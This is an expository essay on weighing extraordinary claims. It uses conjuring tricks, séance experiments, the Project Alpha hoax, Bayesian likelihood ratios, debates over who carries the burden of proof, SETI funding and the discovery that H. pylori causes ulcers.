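Another reader mentions an idea from the British mentalist Derren Brown. A mind reader hands you a book and asks you to think of a word in it. Someone who could really read minds would not need the book, but a trick may depend on it. Suppose 95 per cent of fake mind readers would use such a prop, but only 20 per cent of real ones would. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, so the book favours a trick by almost five to one. That would more than cancel the factor of 1.1 in favour of magic from a spectator's failure to find the method. When Davey tried to produce a line from a book that a sitter named Miss Symons had chosen, he asked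 her to think of a page and a line whose numbers were both below ten. A spirit who could read a closed book should not have needed that limit.

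## Where does the comparison with a magic trick hold, and where does it fail?

The magic-trick argument starts from the premise that most spectators cannot work out how a good trick is done. *Cognitive conflict and restructuring* describes twenty short films of tricks that psychologists use as puzzles because few viewers solve them. In one, a magician holds up a small red ball, shakes his hand and seems to produce a second. Viewers assume that both balls are solid, though they have seen only the fronts. But the researchers wanted difficult puzzles, so we can't judge from their films how hard tricks are in general.

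*It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?* (Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn, 2018) reports an experiment in which 120 students in London each watched one of three versions of an easy card trick. The magician put the queen of clubs on top of the pack, then took a duplicate out of his back pocket, where he had put it beforehand.

In the plain version, he showed that his hand was empty before reaching into the pocket, and 87.5 per cent of the students realised that there were two queens. In another version, he moved his hand as if hiding a card in it, clumsily enough for people to notice, and went straight to the pocket. Only 12.5 per cent of that group mentioned a duplicate, and most thought he had carried the card across in his palm. For a third group, he made the same suspicious movement, but then stopped and opened his hand to show that it was empty. Only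 one of these forty students still suggested that he had hidden the card in his palm, but just 60 per cent realised that there was a duplicate, even though they had seen an empty hand, as the first group had.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that people keep an assumption from the false solution even after ruling it out. Someone who suspects that the magician palmed the queen assumes that a single queen moved to the pocket. When the magician's palm turns out to be empty, they look for another way the queen could have got there and don't ask whether there is a second queen.

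The likelihood ratio in the magic-trick argument therefore depends heavily on the performance. If 12.5 per cent of spectators miss the method, one spectator's failure to spot it favours magic by a factor of up to 8. If 40 per cent miss it, the factor is at most 2.5, and if 87.5 per cent miss it, at most about 1.1. All three figures come from performances that used the same method, a duplicate queen. A spectator who feels sure of having ruled out every trick method cannot tell from that feeling which figure to use.

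### How conjurors help spectators to exclude the wrong things

Scientific American's *Houdini's Skeptical Advice* describes a trick that the magician Harry Houdini performed at home in 1922 for Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes and a committed spiritualist. Conan Doyle hung a slate wherever he liked. He cut open one of four cork balls to check that it was ordinary, then chose another and left it to soak in white ink. He walked down the street, wrote "Mene, mene, tekel, upharsin" on a piece of paper and put it in his pocket. When he returned and held the wet ball against the slate, it stuck there, rolled across the surface and wrote the same words.

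Each choice Conan Doyle made seemed to rule out a method. Houdini apparently could not have prepared the spot where the slate hung, or known which ball Conan Doyle would pick or what he would write. But Conan Doyle cut open a different ball from the one that wrote on the slate. He could learn about the other three from it only if all four were alike, which a conjuror would want him to assume.

Houdini told Conan Doyle it was "pure trickery" and begged him not to call things supernatural "just because you cannot explain them", but Conan Doyle went on believing that Houdini had psychic powers.

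Magicians can also use a method that spectators would find obvious if they noticed it. *Illusions of Imagery and Magical Experiences* describes a magician who makes a cigarette vanish by dropping it into his lap in full view. Spectators typically miss the drop because he has drawn their attention elsewhere. They don't realise their attention lapsed, so they feel entitled to rule out anything so simple.

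Some magicians worry about ruling out too many explanations. According to their "Too Perfect" theory, an audience that can see only one possible method will settle on it and be right. The theory is unpopular, and the magician Tommy Wonder called it one of the worst ideas to appear in magic for a long time. *Too perfect to be good?* reports that another magician, John Carney, suggested leaving the audience a plausible but wrong explanation.

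### When the audience believes it

Most people at a magic show assume there is a method. Benassi, Singer and Reynolds (1980), in *Occult belief*, tested what happens without that assumption. A magician was introduced to a class as either a psychic or a conjuror, then performed. Students who expected a psychic gave more psychic explanations, but more than half of each group considered such explanations, according to a summary by Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues (2018), in *Magic Performances*.

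In 1944, 70 to 80 per cent of a class said that a magician's demonstration had convinced them that psychic phenomena were real. An account from the Center for Inquiry (1980) describes a performer called Steve who held sealed envelopes to his forehead, announced the questions inside and opened each envelope to check. Students gasped, and the organisers, fascinated by the effect, repeated the hoax for more than half a dozen classes. In the standard version of this trick, the performer knows the first question in advance and reads each new question while pretending to check the previous one.

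Later experiments had more mixed results. In *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation*, Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn (2015) showed 91 students a trick with six candles. A volunteer wrote five living people's names and one dead person's on slips of paper. The magician put a lit candle on each slip, and she blew them all out. About twenty seconds later, the candle on the dead person's name relit. Students rated possible explanations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

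| What the students had read | Psychic powers | Trickery |
|---|---|---|
| He is a psychic | 2.82 | 5.02 |
| He is a magician | 2.11 | 5.89 |

Both groups preferred trickery. They had just heard a lecture on the science of magic, which probably helped.

Lesaffre and colleagues then tested a more emotional performance, in which a magician pretended to contact the dead father or grandmother of a woman in the audience who was secretly his accomplice. Psychic explanations scored about a point higher than they had for a set of ordinary tricks. Across three experiments with 261 students, calling the performer a psychic rather than a magician in the booklet made no detectable difference, and 96 students agreed with both explanations.

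The experimenters first told everyone that the man had passed most of a university research unit's preliminary tests and had scored significantly better than chance. Those in the magician group then read that, as far as anyone knew, he had no real powers. They had two conflicting statements from people they had reason to trust, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that people believe in psychic powers even after learning that they are watching a magician.

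*Talking to the dead in the classroom* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar séance, watched by 419 students in Switzerland. An opening trick with a die failed, and the performer was deliberately awkward. On the rating scales, about 65 per cent of the students gave a psychic explanation and only about a tenth gave a conjuring one. But the students also gave their opinions in their own words, and of the 385 whose comments the researchers sorted, 120 clearly described a psychic event and 167 expressed doubts. The high ratings for psychic powers therefore probably overstate how sure many students were.

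*Experiencing misinformation* (Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to explain the trick in advance. The researchers divided 225 prospective students into three groups before a séance of this kind. One group got no warning, another read that the performer was a magician without psychic powers, and the third also learned his methods, which included a helper in the audience, an electronic die and vague statements that fit almost anybody. Belief in psychic phenomena rose after the séance among those without a warning, but not significantly among those who knew the methods. The results for the general warning fell in between, and its effect on psychic explanations did not differ significantly from the detailed warning's. In a second experiment, with 125 students, the researchers revealed the methods afterwards. Belief fell, and it was still lower a week later among those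 who answered again.

Doubters who can name the method may well persuade more people, but that doesn't affect the argument's logic. Still, saying that audiences never believe in magic is a poor defense of the argument, since they reject magic largely because they know they are at a magic show.

Kuhn and colleagues also found that students who already believed in psychic powers were more likely to see them in the séance. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing views. They may be right, but people who reasoned perfectly by Bayes' rule from different prior probabilities would show the same pattern.

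Someone who rejects a psychic explanation for a trick can still accept an ordinary one that is just as wrong. *Magic makes you believe, even if you know it's a trick*, from Goldsmiths, University of London, summarises research in which 90 undergraduates watched a performer work out which hand held a coin. He falsely claimed to be reading tiny facial expressions and other bodily or psychological signs. The demonstration made students more inclined to believe in such skills, whether they thought he was a magician or a psychologist.

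Audiences also report things that never happened. Wiseman, Greening and Smith (2003), in *Belief in the paranormal and suggestion in the seance room*, staged a séance in which an actor suggested that a table was levitating. The table stayed still, but about a third of the participants later said it had moved, and believers in the paranormal said so more often than disbelievers. In a second experiment, believers were more suggestible than disbelievers only when the suggestion fitted their beliefs.

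Davey's sitters misdescribed writing that was really on the slates, but here the table never moved. If a third of the people around a stationary table will say that it moved, one such report has a likelihood ratio of at most 3. Ten such reports are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, because all ten witnesses heard the same actor.

### Project Alpha

Claimants may answer that scientists, unlike students, are not easy to fool. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*, the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell gave Washington University in St Louis $500,000 in 1979 for a psychical research laboratory. Two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, proposed a hoax to James Randi, a magician who spent much of his career exposing psychics. The teenagers presented themselves to the laboratory as psychics who could bend metal by thought.

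Phillips (2015), the laboratory's director, collected the competing accounts in *The Project Alpha Papers*. Randi offered the staff free advice on preventing trickery and warned them not to let subjects change the procedure during a test. At first the staff gave Shaw and Edwards considerable freedom to show what they could do, and the two fooled them, often with simple misdirection.

In August 1981 the staff described the apparent effects at a convention of parapsychologists. By then they had talked to Randi and heard a rumour that their subjects were cheating, so they had added words such as "apparently" to their paper. Phillips also said in a video that they did not claim the effects were genuine. That summer they began to follow Randi's advice. Once they imposed strict controls, they saw no psychic effects, and they stopped working with the pair in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax at a press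 conference on 28 January 1983, a date given in a government memo later released by the CIA.

The Skeptic's Dictionary reports that Shaw and Edwards fooled the scientists for four years, through more than 160 hours of experiments. Phillips disputes this, and Psi Encyclopedia's *James Randi* also treats the success of Randi's hoaxes as exaggerated. Both Phillips and Randi had reputations to defend, but the laboratory presented its negative results in August 1982, months before the press conference. The staff were wrong at first and then corrected themselves with a conjuror's help.

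The laboratory staff's initial mistake shows that research training gives limited protection against sleight of hand. A scientist who says "I watched closely and saw no trick" deserves about as much credence as any other attentive person, unless the scientist also knows conjuring. But we cannot tell from one laboratory how often experts fall for tricks, especially since Randi chose this one because he expected its staff to miss the fraud. There was also no genuine metal-bender to compare with Shaw and Edwards.

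The episode also does not show that trickery is impossible to exclude, because the staff managed to set up conditions in which those two young men could no longer bend a spoon. They did not need to work out how each spoon had bent to do this.

The writer Martin Gardner thought the researchers should have treated the pair as likely cheats from the first day and used hidden cameras. Phillips replied that a university ethics committee would have objected to the cameras. His policy of letting subjects work freely at first is a reasonable way to learn what they claim to do, provided nobody counts those sessions as evidence that they can do it.

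### When nobody is trying to deceive

The comparison fails when the ordinary explanation involves nobody who could evade the investigator's checks. Shaw and Edwards could wait until an experimenter looked away, and a medium who feared detection could let nothing happen that evening. Suppose instead that an astronomer records flashes from a star, and no known process seems able to produce them. A faulty detector or sunlight glinting off satellites might be responsible, and neither would change because someone was checking for it. The astronomer can point the telescope at empty sky to see whether the flashes continue, or ask a colleague on another continent to watch the same star.

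Because of this difference, the serious rival explanation is error rather than deception. The difference also weakens the argument somewhat, because nobody has designed the fault to escape notice. If a year of careful checking would expose nine in ten such faults, finding none in that year raises the odds of a real phenomenon over a fault by a factor of up to 10. An audience's failure to explain a good trick raises the odds of real magic by a factor of about 1.1.

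Even so, errors can look designed when nobody intended to fool anyone. A large survey may record millions of readings, and astronomers give most attention to the strangest, so the errors they examine will tend to be the ones that look most like discoveries.

A more serious difference is that we know in advance that a stage trick has a method. If a theatre audience gives magic a prior probability of one in a million, it can assign nearly all the rest to trickery, so the odds favour trickery by almost a million to one. The astronomer doesn't know in advance that there was an error. If a new physical process also has a prior of one in a million, but an error that would produce these flashes has a prior of one in 1,000, the odds favour error by only 1,000 to 1. Anyone as confident of error as the audience is of trickery would overstate those odds by a factor of about a thousand.

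The answer can even reverse for a less radical claim. If an unusual kind of stellar flare would be enough to explain the flashes, and its prior probability is one in 100, the odds favour the flare by 10 to 1, even though the astronomer is exactly as baffled as before. This weakens the argument, because the comparison with a trick relies on our knowledge that no stage trick has ever turned out to be magic. Some puzzling laboratory results did turn out to be something new, such as the glow that led to the discovery of X-rays.

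A metal-bender's performance falls between a magic show and an astronomical observation. Nobody has announced a trick, but magicians can bend spoons too, and the performer is free to use their methods.

The magic-trick argument is weakest against results that hostile observers can repeat under their own conditions. Suppose a genuine effect would appear in a critic's laboratory 80 per cent of the time, and a trick or error would produce the same result only 5 per cent of the time. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 16, and five independent successes multiply the odds that the effect is genuine by about a million. More sessions at the claimant's laboratory would not raise the odds this much, because the same trick or error could happen again.

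When critics can repeat a result, it is very hard to believe that the original claimant was deceiving people. The result could still be an error if the critics all used the same type of faulty detector. Repetition also doesn't establish what causes the effect. A sceptic can buy a magic trick, follow the instructions and make a coin seem to vanish every time, even though the cause is ordinary.

### What would count as real magic?

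A doubter who takes the argument seriously should be able to describe evidence that would favour magic over a trick. Phillips summarises a 1983 proposal by the sociologist Harry Collins that experimenters set a strict procedure and challenge magicians to produce the same effect under it. A magician would not have to attend every experiment, and the challenge would give some idea of how often trickery succeeds in those conditions.

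Suppose forty conjurors try to bend a spoon under such a procedure, with a large prize and plenty of time to prepare, and all of them fail. The rule credited to Laplace puts the chance that the next conjuror will succeed at one in 42. If a claimant then bends the spoon, the likelihood ratio is up to 42, which is far too little for a claim that starts with odds of one to a million. But if the claimant also succeeded under three other procedures, each as difficult and with no weakness in common, the combined ratio would be about three million, and the odds would favour the power by about 3 to 1. The prize is needed because forty half-hearted failures would be weak evidence of what a determined cheat could do.

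Critics can also ask for something a trick cannot easily supply. A fake mind reader has to get the information from somewhere, such as an electronic die, a helper or a glimpse inside an envelope. No such method can reveal a number that does not exist yet. Someone who claims to see the future could publish ten digits in several newspapers on Monday. On Tuesday, three groups of critics who distrust one another could each generate ten random digits and seal them. They would then open the three lists together and add them digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. Unless all three groups conspired, nobody could arrange the result, and the claimant would have one chance in ten billion of matching it by luck.

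If the digits matched, doubters could still suspect that the critics had conspired, but they would have to treat that as a specific allegation with its own probability. They could not dismiss the result just by saying that conjurors do baffling things, because conjurors do not perform this feat under these conditions.

A claimant may refuse such tests, saying that the power works only among friendly observers. That could be true, but a trick would also work best among friendly observers, so no one could tell from their reports whether they had seen a power or a trick.

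## Should the person who makes the claim carry the burden?

A claimant who refuses a fair test has neglected a duty only if the claimant was responsible for testing the claim. Writers who think one side of an argument has more to prove often start with Richard Whately, an English clergyman who published a textbook on rhetoric in 1828. Whately held that a presumption belongs to whichever position is already established. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, quote his warning that this does not mean "a preponderance of probability" in the position's favour. The presumption only determines which side must argue next.

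Whately compared people who have a presumption on their side to soldiers in a besieged fort, a comparison that Pigliucci and Boudry repeat. The soldiers may be safe behind the walls but lose if they march out to fight in the open. Similarly, people who hold an established view can lose an argument by offering a weak defence that nobody was entitled to demand. Not offering one is a good way to win the argument, but it doesn't show that their view is worth keeping.

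Opponents can also disagree about who has the burden of proof. In a dialogue by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, Hylas says he will go on believing in matter until somebody gives him good reasons not to. Philonous, who denies that matter exists, answers that the proof "should lie on him who has the affirmative". Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, point out that despite this disagreement, both men assume that one of them must have more of the burden.

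### Positive claims and improbable ones

Many sceptics still use Philonous's rule and put the burden on whoever makes the "positive" claim. Pigliucci and Boudry, who are sceptics themselves, reject the rule, partly because anybody can reword a positive claim as a negative one. "Some people can bend metal by thought" means the same as "It is false that nobody can bend metal by thought". If the burden depended on the wording, the claimant could avoid it by choosing the second sentence.

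The rule also gives the wrong answer in some cases. Historians make a positive claim when they say that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps, and people who deny it make a negative one. But the deniers have the burden, because the evidence against them is already overwhelming. People can also prove some negatives. Pigliucci and Boudry, for example, could empty their pockets to show that they did not have a million dollars on them.

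They think the burden depends instead on how plausible each side is beforehand, given what the relevant experts agree on. The rule about positive claims seems right in arguments about the paranormal only because the believer is usually the one asserting that something improbable exists. They also think the burden can move. When scientists first proposed that human activity was warming the climate, doubters could reasonably ask for more evidence. The scientists supplied it, and the burden is now on the doubters.

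People already argue roughly this way. *Burden of Proof* (1998), which examines media debates about astrology, parapsychology and UFOs, describes a general rule that whoever challenges accepted opinion has to argue for their position. Someone who says that 2 + 2 = 5, for example, has to defend it.

An obvious objection is that accepted opinion may be ignorant. In Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, plausibility, and Greek tragedy*, a reader complains that three centuries ago, judging treatments by their plausibility would have stopped anyone from giving citrus fruit to people with scurvy. The writer replies that plausibility in those days came mostly from experience. Even a low prior probability would not have prevented a ship's surgeon from giving lemons to half the sick sailors and comparing the two groups.

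But a low prior leaves open who has to collect the evidence, so giving that job to the claimant requires some further reason.

### Who is best placed to do the work?

One such reason is that a claim that something exists is often easier to establish than to refute. Pigliucci and Boudry write that somebody would have to watch the Earth's entire surface all the time to show that no alien spacecraft ever visits. A believer would need only one spacecraft to prove the claim, so it makes sense to ask the believer to produce it.

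Doubters can still learn something without searching everywhere. If a sonar survey would detect a large unknown animal in a lake nine times out of ten, and it finds nothing, the odds that the animal exists fall to a tenth of what they were. If a second, equally sensitive survey also finds nothing, and its chance of missing the animal is independent of the first survey's, the odds fall to a hundredth of their original value.

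A claimant who must exclude every possible trick and error is no more likely to finish than a sceptic who must watch the whole sky. The difficulty of searching is therefore a reason to make claimants produce an example, but not to make them rule out every other possible cause of it.

Claimants also usually have better access to the evidence. They have the apparatus and the notes, they know who was in the room, and they can often repeat the experiment. Dare and Kingsbury compare this with tax law, which in most countries makes taxpayers prove how much they earned. The New Zealand tax authority says this is because the facts are known mainly to taxpayers, who also control the records.

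Another example from the same source points the other way. Someone who sells a used car knows far more about it than the buyer does, but under the old rule of *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware"), the buyer has to find the faults. The seller has a motive to hide them, so a buyer who relied on the seller's word would often end up with a bad car. A claimant resembles both the taxpayer and the car seller. Hasted could say who had handled the spoon before Geller did, but like anyone with a striking result, he had some reason to hope that it was genuine. Claimants should therefore open their records, and other people should still look for faults themselves.

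Another consideration is time, since a strange claim takes a minute to make and may take months to check. Suppose an institute receives 500 reports a year, one of them genuine, and can investigate ten. If it chooses at random, the genuine report has a 2 per cent chance of being investigated. Now suppose it first asks all the claimants to repeat the effect with a few simple precautions, such as using a spoon somebody else bought, and 95 per cent of the mistaken ones fail. About 25 mistaken reports remain along with the genuine one, which now has about a 38 per cent chance of being investigated.

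Placing the burden on the claimant works only if a genuine effect would survive the precautions and the claimant can take them. A farmer who sees a stone fall from the sky cannot make it happen again, but the institute could ask for the stone.

Trying to disprove some claims would waste investigators' time, no matter how much they had. Aijaz and colleagues imagine someone who claims that the Crimean War was faked. If historians produced letters, photographs and graves, the claimant could say that the conspirators had faked those too. Asking for the claimant's reasons has at least some chance of making progress.

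### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far the only aim has been to find out what is true. Pigliucci and Boudry call a burden *evidential* if it depends only on how plausible the claim is, and *prudential* if it also depends on one mistake being worse than the other. A question about whether a food additive is harmful can involve either kind. For a curious chemist, wrongly calling the additive harmful is no worse than wrongly calling it harmless. For a health minister, wrongly calling it harmless is worse, because people will eat it. Someone who picks up a gun should likewise treat it as loaded until they have checked, even if it probably isn't. The presumption of innocence is also prudential, and the error-cost threshold measures how strong that presumption should be.

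*The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, a chapter in an online textbook, describes a pesticide manufacturer that misplaces the burden of proof by announcing that its product is safe to use on tomatoes because nobody has evidence that it is not. The manufacturer treats its own position as the default, but wrongly calling the pesticide safe could poison people, and the manufacturer is in the best position to test it.

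Even when being wrong one way would be worse than being wrong the other, people have to consider how plausible the harm is. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of mobile phones and cancer. Cancer is terrible, but phones emit low-energy radiation, so officials also have to weigh how plausible it is that this radiation could cause cancer. If they looked only at how bad the harm would be, they would have a reason to ban almost anything.

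For many strange claims, wrongly believing does about as little harm as wrongly doubting. Bertrand Russell imagined a teapot in orbit around the sun, and nobody would suffer from either mistake about it. A bent spoon is usually just as harmless. But if the person who bent it offers to cure a diabetic, wrongly believing in the power and stopping insulin could be fatal. The patient should therefore ask for much stronger evidence than somebody watching the same performance at a party would need.

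### Do people who only want the truth need a burden?

Dare and Kingsbury accept unequal burdens when something other than truth matters most. In a formal debate, for example, the judges let a bad argument stand if the other team fails to rebut it, because they are comparing the debaters' skill. In safety decisions, avoiding harm comes first. Dare and Kingsbury describe a handyman who has come to clean gutters but whose ladder is too short. If the property owner offers a longer one, the owner has to show that it is safe, because a fall would be much worse than an uncleaned gutter.

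They think courts also put protection from unreasonable searches ahead of truth. New Zealand police found marijuana in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, who led a campaign to reform the drug laws. The judge dismissed the charge because the search had been unreasonable, even though the marijuana was evidence that Fowlie had the drug.

Legal burdens of proof also let courts decide cases when they lack information, partly because they refuse to hear some of it. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994) quotes the legal writer Richard Gaskins, who explained that courts keep themselves ignorant of third-hand reports and lay people's guesses about technical matters, for example. Scientists can usually go and look for the missing information.

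Dare and Kingsbury argue that when people want only the truth, everyone has the same burden of proof. Giving an established theory the benefit of the doubt means holding it to a lower standard than its rivals, and there is no reason to expect this to lead to the truth more often. They agree that someone with a new theory usually has more work to do, but only because other people have already done the work for the old one.

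Suppose two theories begin at even odds, and ten independent experiments each favour the first by a factor of 2. The odds are now 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the first theory. Someone who still prefers the second needs ten equally strong results in its favour to get back to even odds. The standard is the same for both theories because each experiment counts equally, but the second now needs much more new evidence.

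This restates the argument from a low prior probability. When the next experiment begins, the prior odds against the second theory are 1,024 to 1. Dare and Kingsbury would ask its supporters for exactly as much evidence as would someone who said that the theory's improbability gave them a heavier burden.

Dare and Kingsbury also allow an unequal burden in an inquiry into the truth if it makes finding the truth more likely, which is how they justify the rules on taxes and used cars. The arguments from access and cost apply the same reasoning to strange phenomena. If claimants' records and preliminary tests help investigators find the few genuine effects, Dare and Kingsbury should accept a rule that requires claimants to provide this evidence.

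In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford raised a different objection. A court must act, so it needs a threshold for how sure it must be before it convicts. But people discussing whether something is true often only want to adjust how strongly they believe it. If a report leads readers to raise their probability for telepathy from one in a million to one in 10,000, they have learned something without either side winning the argument. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* reports Hahn and Oaksford's view that writers on argument had borrowed the burden of proof from law too readily, in a "hasty transference".

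That paper answers with an example from Wigmore, the evidence scholar. One man wants an investor to put money into his property, and another man advises against it. The investor will pay only if convinced the property is profitable, so the first man fails if doubt remains. He has the burden of persuasion, although no court is involved. Wigmore added that the second man still takes a risk if he says nothing, because he cannot tell how little it might take to convince the investor.

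The example shows that burdens exist outside court, which Hahn and Oaksford can accept, but it relies on the investor having to decide what to do with the money. Scientists face similar decisions when they choose which papers to publish or which experiments to pay for, and each decision needs its own threshold of evidence. Between decisions, they can simply revise their estimates. A claimant who has not met the burden for publication may still have provided some evidence, and Hahn and Oaksford's account helps critics avoid the mistake of treating "not proved" as "no evidence".

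### Having evidence and presenting it

Aijaz and colleagues try to reconcile Dare and Kingsbury with the people who see unequal burdens everywhere by distinguishing two meanings of "burden of proof". An *attitudinal burden* is the duty to have enough evidence for what you believe. A *dialectical burden* is the duty to present evidence to other people in a discussion. An astronomer who believes that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles needs good evidence, but does not have to repeat Newton's arguments at every seminar.

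They agree with Dare and Kingsbury about having evidence. If a claim has a probability of 30 per cent, its denial has a probability of 70 per cent, and whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. People who want only the truth therefore cannot hold the two sides to different standards. Different standards are needed only when one mistake would be worse than the other, as with the ladder.

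They think unequal burdens of presenting evidence are common, even among people who want only the truth, because nobody has time to discuss everything. Someone who announces cold fusion, a nuclear reaction near room temperature that would give off useful heat, has to explain why others should take the announcement seriously. But the claimant does not have to prove the case before others have to respond. Mentioning a good source, such as a leaked government document, may be enough to make the burdens equal.

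These duties are also only rules of thumb for keeping a discussion efficient. If a sensational rumour is spreading and people are likely to believe it, it may be best to rebut it at once instead of waiting for whoever started it to defend it.

The strength of a claimant's duty to provide evidence depends partly on how easily they can provide it. The pianist Edward Steuermann once met a man who had written an essay to show that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. When Steuermann said that he did so himself, the man told him he was lying. Aijaz and colleagues point out that Steuermann could easily have defended himself if there had been a piano in the room and a piece they both knew. A performer who says he can soften a spoon in seconds should be able to defend his claim just as easily when a critic hands him a spoon.

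This seems the best answer to Dare and Kingsbury, but it requires less of claimants than many sceptics want. The duty to present evidence is close to a burden of production, and a claimant can fulfil it without excluding every ordinary explanation. The duty to have evidence is more demanding, since nobody should believe in the power unless the ordinary explanations have become improbable enough. But that duty applies to everyone who believes in the power, not just the person who first reported it, and also to a critic who believes that somebody cheated.

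### New ideas and searches without money

Deming complains that people often quote the maxim about extraordinary claims, without explanation, to end a discussion of something merely new, such as cold fusion. His strict test ignores earlier failures if any condition has changed, so the first success would put the evidence at "one-to-zero in favor".

Physicists had other reasons for doubt, however. Well-tested nuclear physics predicts that a reaction producing so much heat would also produce a great deal of radiation, which the experimenters did not find. But Deming is right that the maxim can hide a bad argument. *Beware Change-Blocking Priors* notes that people who quote it sometimes mean only that a claim would have big implications if true, which is no reason to doubt the claim.

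Deming also objects that science should not have two standards of evidence. Mainstream findings can be unreliable too. In a large project that repeated published psychology studies, only 47 per cent of the original effect sizes fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the repeat. This is a good reason to ask more of ordinary claims, but it doesn't support extraordinary ones. Lord Nicholls explained that even under a single standard, a less probable claim needs stronger evidence.

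A burden of proof can also be unfair because the person who has it cannot afford to meet it. Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) argue in *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* that this has happened to the search for intelligent aliens. Scientists call the idea extraordinary and demand extraordinary evidence, while governments withhold the money needed to find any. They call this "a self-fulfilling prophecy" and would replace the maxim with a rule that hypotheses need evidence to test them and enough funding to collect it.

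They trace the shortage to 1993, when Senator Richard Bryan persuaded the US Congress to stop paying for NASA's search. He said this would "end the Great Martian Chase at the taxpayers' expense". By contrast, the United States plans to spend more than $10 billion over two decades on a space telescope to look for signs of microbes on distant planets. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) reports that the lack of federal money had "largely destroyed" the field, which needed fellowships, university teaching and equipment. Private donors have kept some searches going.

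One reply is that funding should depend on the chance of success. *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life* (2018), by Loeb and a colleague, compares how many inhabited worlds each kind of search could be expected to find. It concludes that spending about $100 million a decade on detecting alien technology would be justified, which is about a fiftieth of what the telescope will cost over the same period. The figure would fall steeply if life rarely becomes intelligent or if technological civilisations soon die out, and nobody knows whether either is true.

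Eldadi and colleagues are therefore right that a low probability is not enough reason to refuse all funding. A search can be worth paying for if success would matter enough, just as a person may sensibly insure a house that will probably never burn down. But they go too far when they say that decades of investment would make a discovery "ordinary". The money astronomers spend on a telescope doesn't affect whether a strange signal came from aliens or a passing satellite.

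They also argue that intelligent life is not an extraordinary idea, since the observable universe may contain 10²² habitable planets. Having so many planets makes it more probable that aliens exist somewhere, but hardly affects the probability that a particular object passing through the solar system is a spacecraft. Someone could be almost certain that aliens exist and still need very strong evidence that the object is a spacecraft.

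### Bacteria and ulcers

The history of stomach ulcers is a favourite example of scientists putting too heavy a burden of proof on a new idea. According to Scientific American, German anatomists found spiral bacteria in the human stomach in 1875 but could not grow them in a pure culture, and other researchers forgot about the bacteria. A century later, doctors thought that excess acid caused ulcers, and treated them with bland food, antacids and drugs that reduce acid. In 1982 two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the physician Barry Marshall, isolated the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*, which they suspected of causing ulcers.

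| Year | New evidence | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | In a study by Marshall, every patient with a duodenal ulcer had the bacterium, and so did some with gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining), but nobody else. | The bacterium might merely thrive in stomachs that were already damaged. |
| 1984 | Marshall drank a culture of it and developed gastritis. | He was only one person, and he did not get an ulcer. |
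| 1988 | Marshall, Warren and colleagues compared antibiotic and standard treatment in a double-blind trial. Within a year, ulcers returned in about four in five patients who still had the bacterium, but in only one in five who had lost it. | Doctors still had to find the safest and most effective drugs. |

In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection.

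Dare and Kingsbury think scientists treated the acid theory as the default and demanded too much evidence for its rival. They mention that the Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected only eight of 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting, and that Marshall's report was one of them. They also quote the American physician Kimball Atwood, who defended the doctors and argued in 2004 that the story of Marshall and Warren's ostracism is a myth. Atwood pointed out that by the 1980s acid-reducing drugs healed about 95 per cent of ulcers within several weeks and had few side effects. Early antibiotic treatments had more side effects, some of which resembled ulcer symptoms. Dare and Kingsbury concede that this may have justified asking for stronger evidence before changing the treatment.

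Atwood is largely right about suppression. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published letters by Warren and Marshall in 1983 and a full paper in 1984, so one society's rejection did not keep their idea from other doctors. Some of the eleven years before the panel's recommendation were also spent on necessary research, since measuring how many ulcers return within a year takes at least a year.

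His figure of 95 per cent is less persuasive, because it includes ulcers that healed and later returned. Many patients had to take the drugs repeatedly. Waiting for better evidence therefore harmed patients, even though the existing treatment was safe.

Whether the burden was too heavy depends on what people were deciding. To let Marshall give a talk, the society needed only a sign that the idea was worth hearing, and finding a bacterium in every ulcer patient was more than enough. To believe that the bacterium caused ulcers, doctors needed evidence against the ordinary explanation that it had arrived after the ulcers formed. Both explanations predicted the 1983 result, so it could not provide this evidence. The 1988 trial could distinguish between them, because removing a harmless bacterium should not have stopped the ulcers from coming back. To prescribe antibiotics, doctors also needed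 to know their risks.

The case does expose a weakness in using expert agreement to set a prior. Doctors had good evidence that reducing acid heals ulcers. But reducing acid would also have healed ulcers if the bacterium damaged the stomach lining and acid then made the damage worse, so the doctors' evidence about acid did little to rule out bacteria. Dare and Kingsbury say that a consensus is only a convenient summary of the evidence behind it. Anyone who had examined that evidence in 1983 would have found less against Marshall and Warren than the experts' confidence suggested.

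### How much of the dispute is about words?

Pigliucci and Boudry would say that Marshall and Warren had the burden of proof because their idea was less plausible beforehand. Dare and Kingsbury would say that both sides had the same burden, but that the acid theory began in a stronger position. The two pairs might have asked for the same experiments.

Two journal editors could set different burdens of proof and still publish the same papers. The first publishes any claim whose final odds are at least 20 to 1. She gives a strange claim prior odds of 1 to 1,000, so it needs a likelihood ratio of 20,000. The second gives every claim even prior odds because he thinks everyone deserves a fair start, but he puts a heavier burden on claims that contradict established science, publishing them only if their final odds are at least 20,000 to 1. Those claims also need a likelihood ratio of 20,000.

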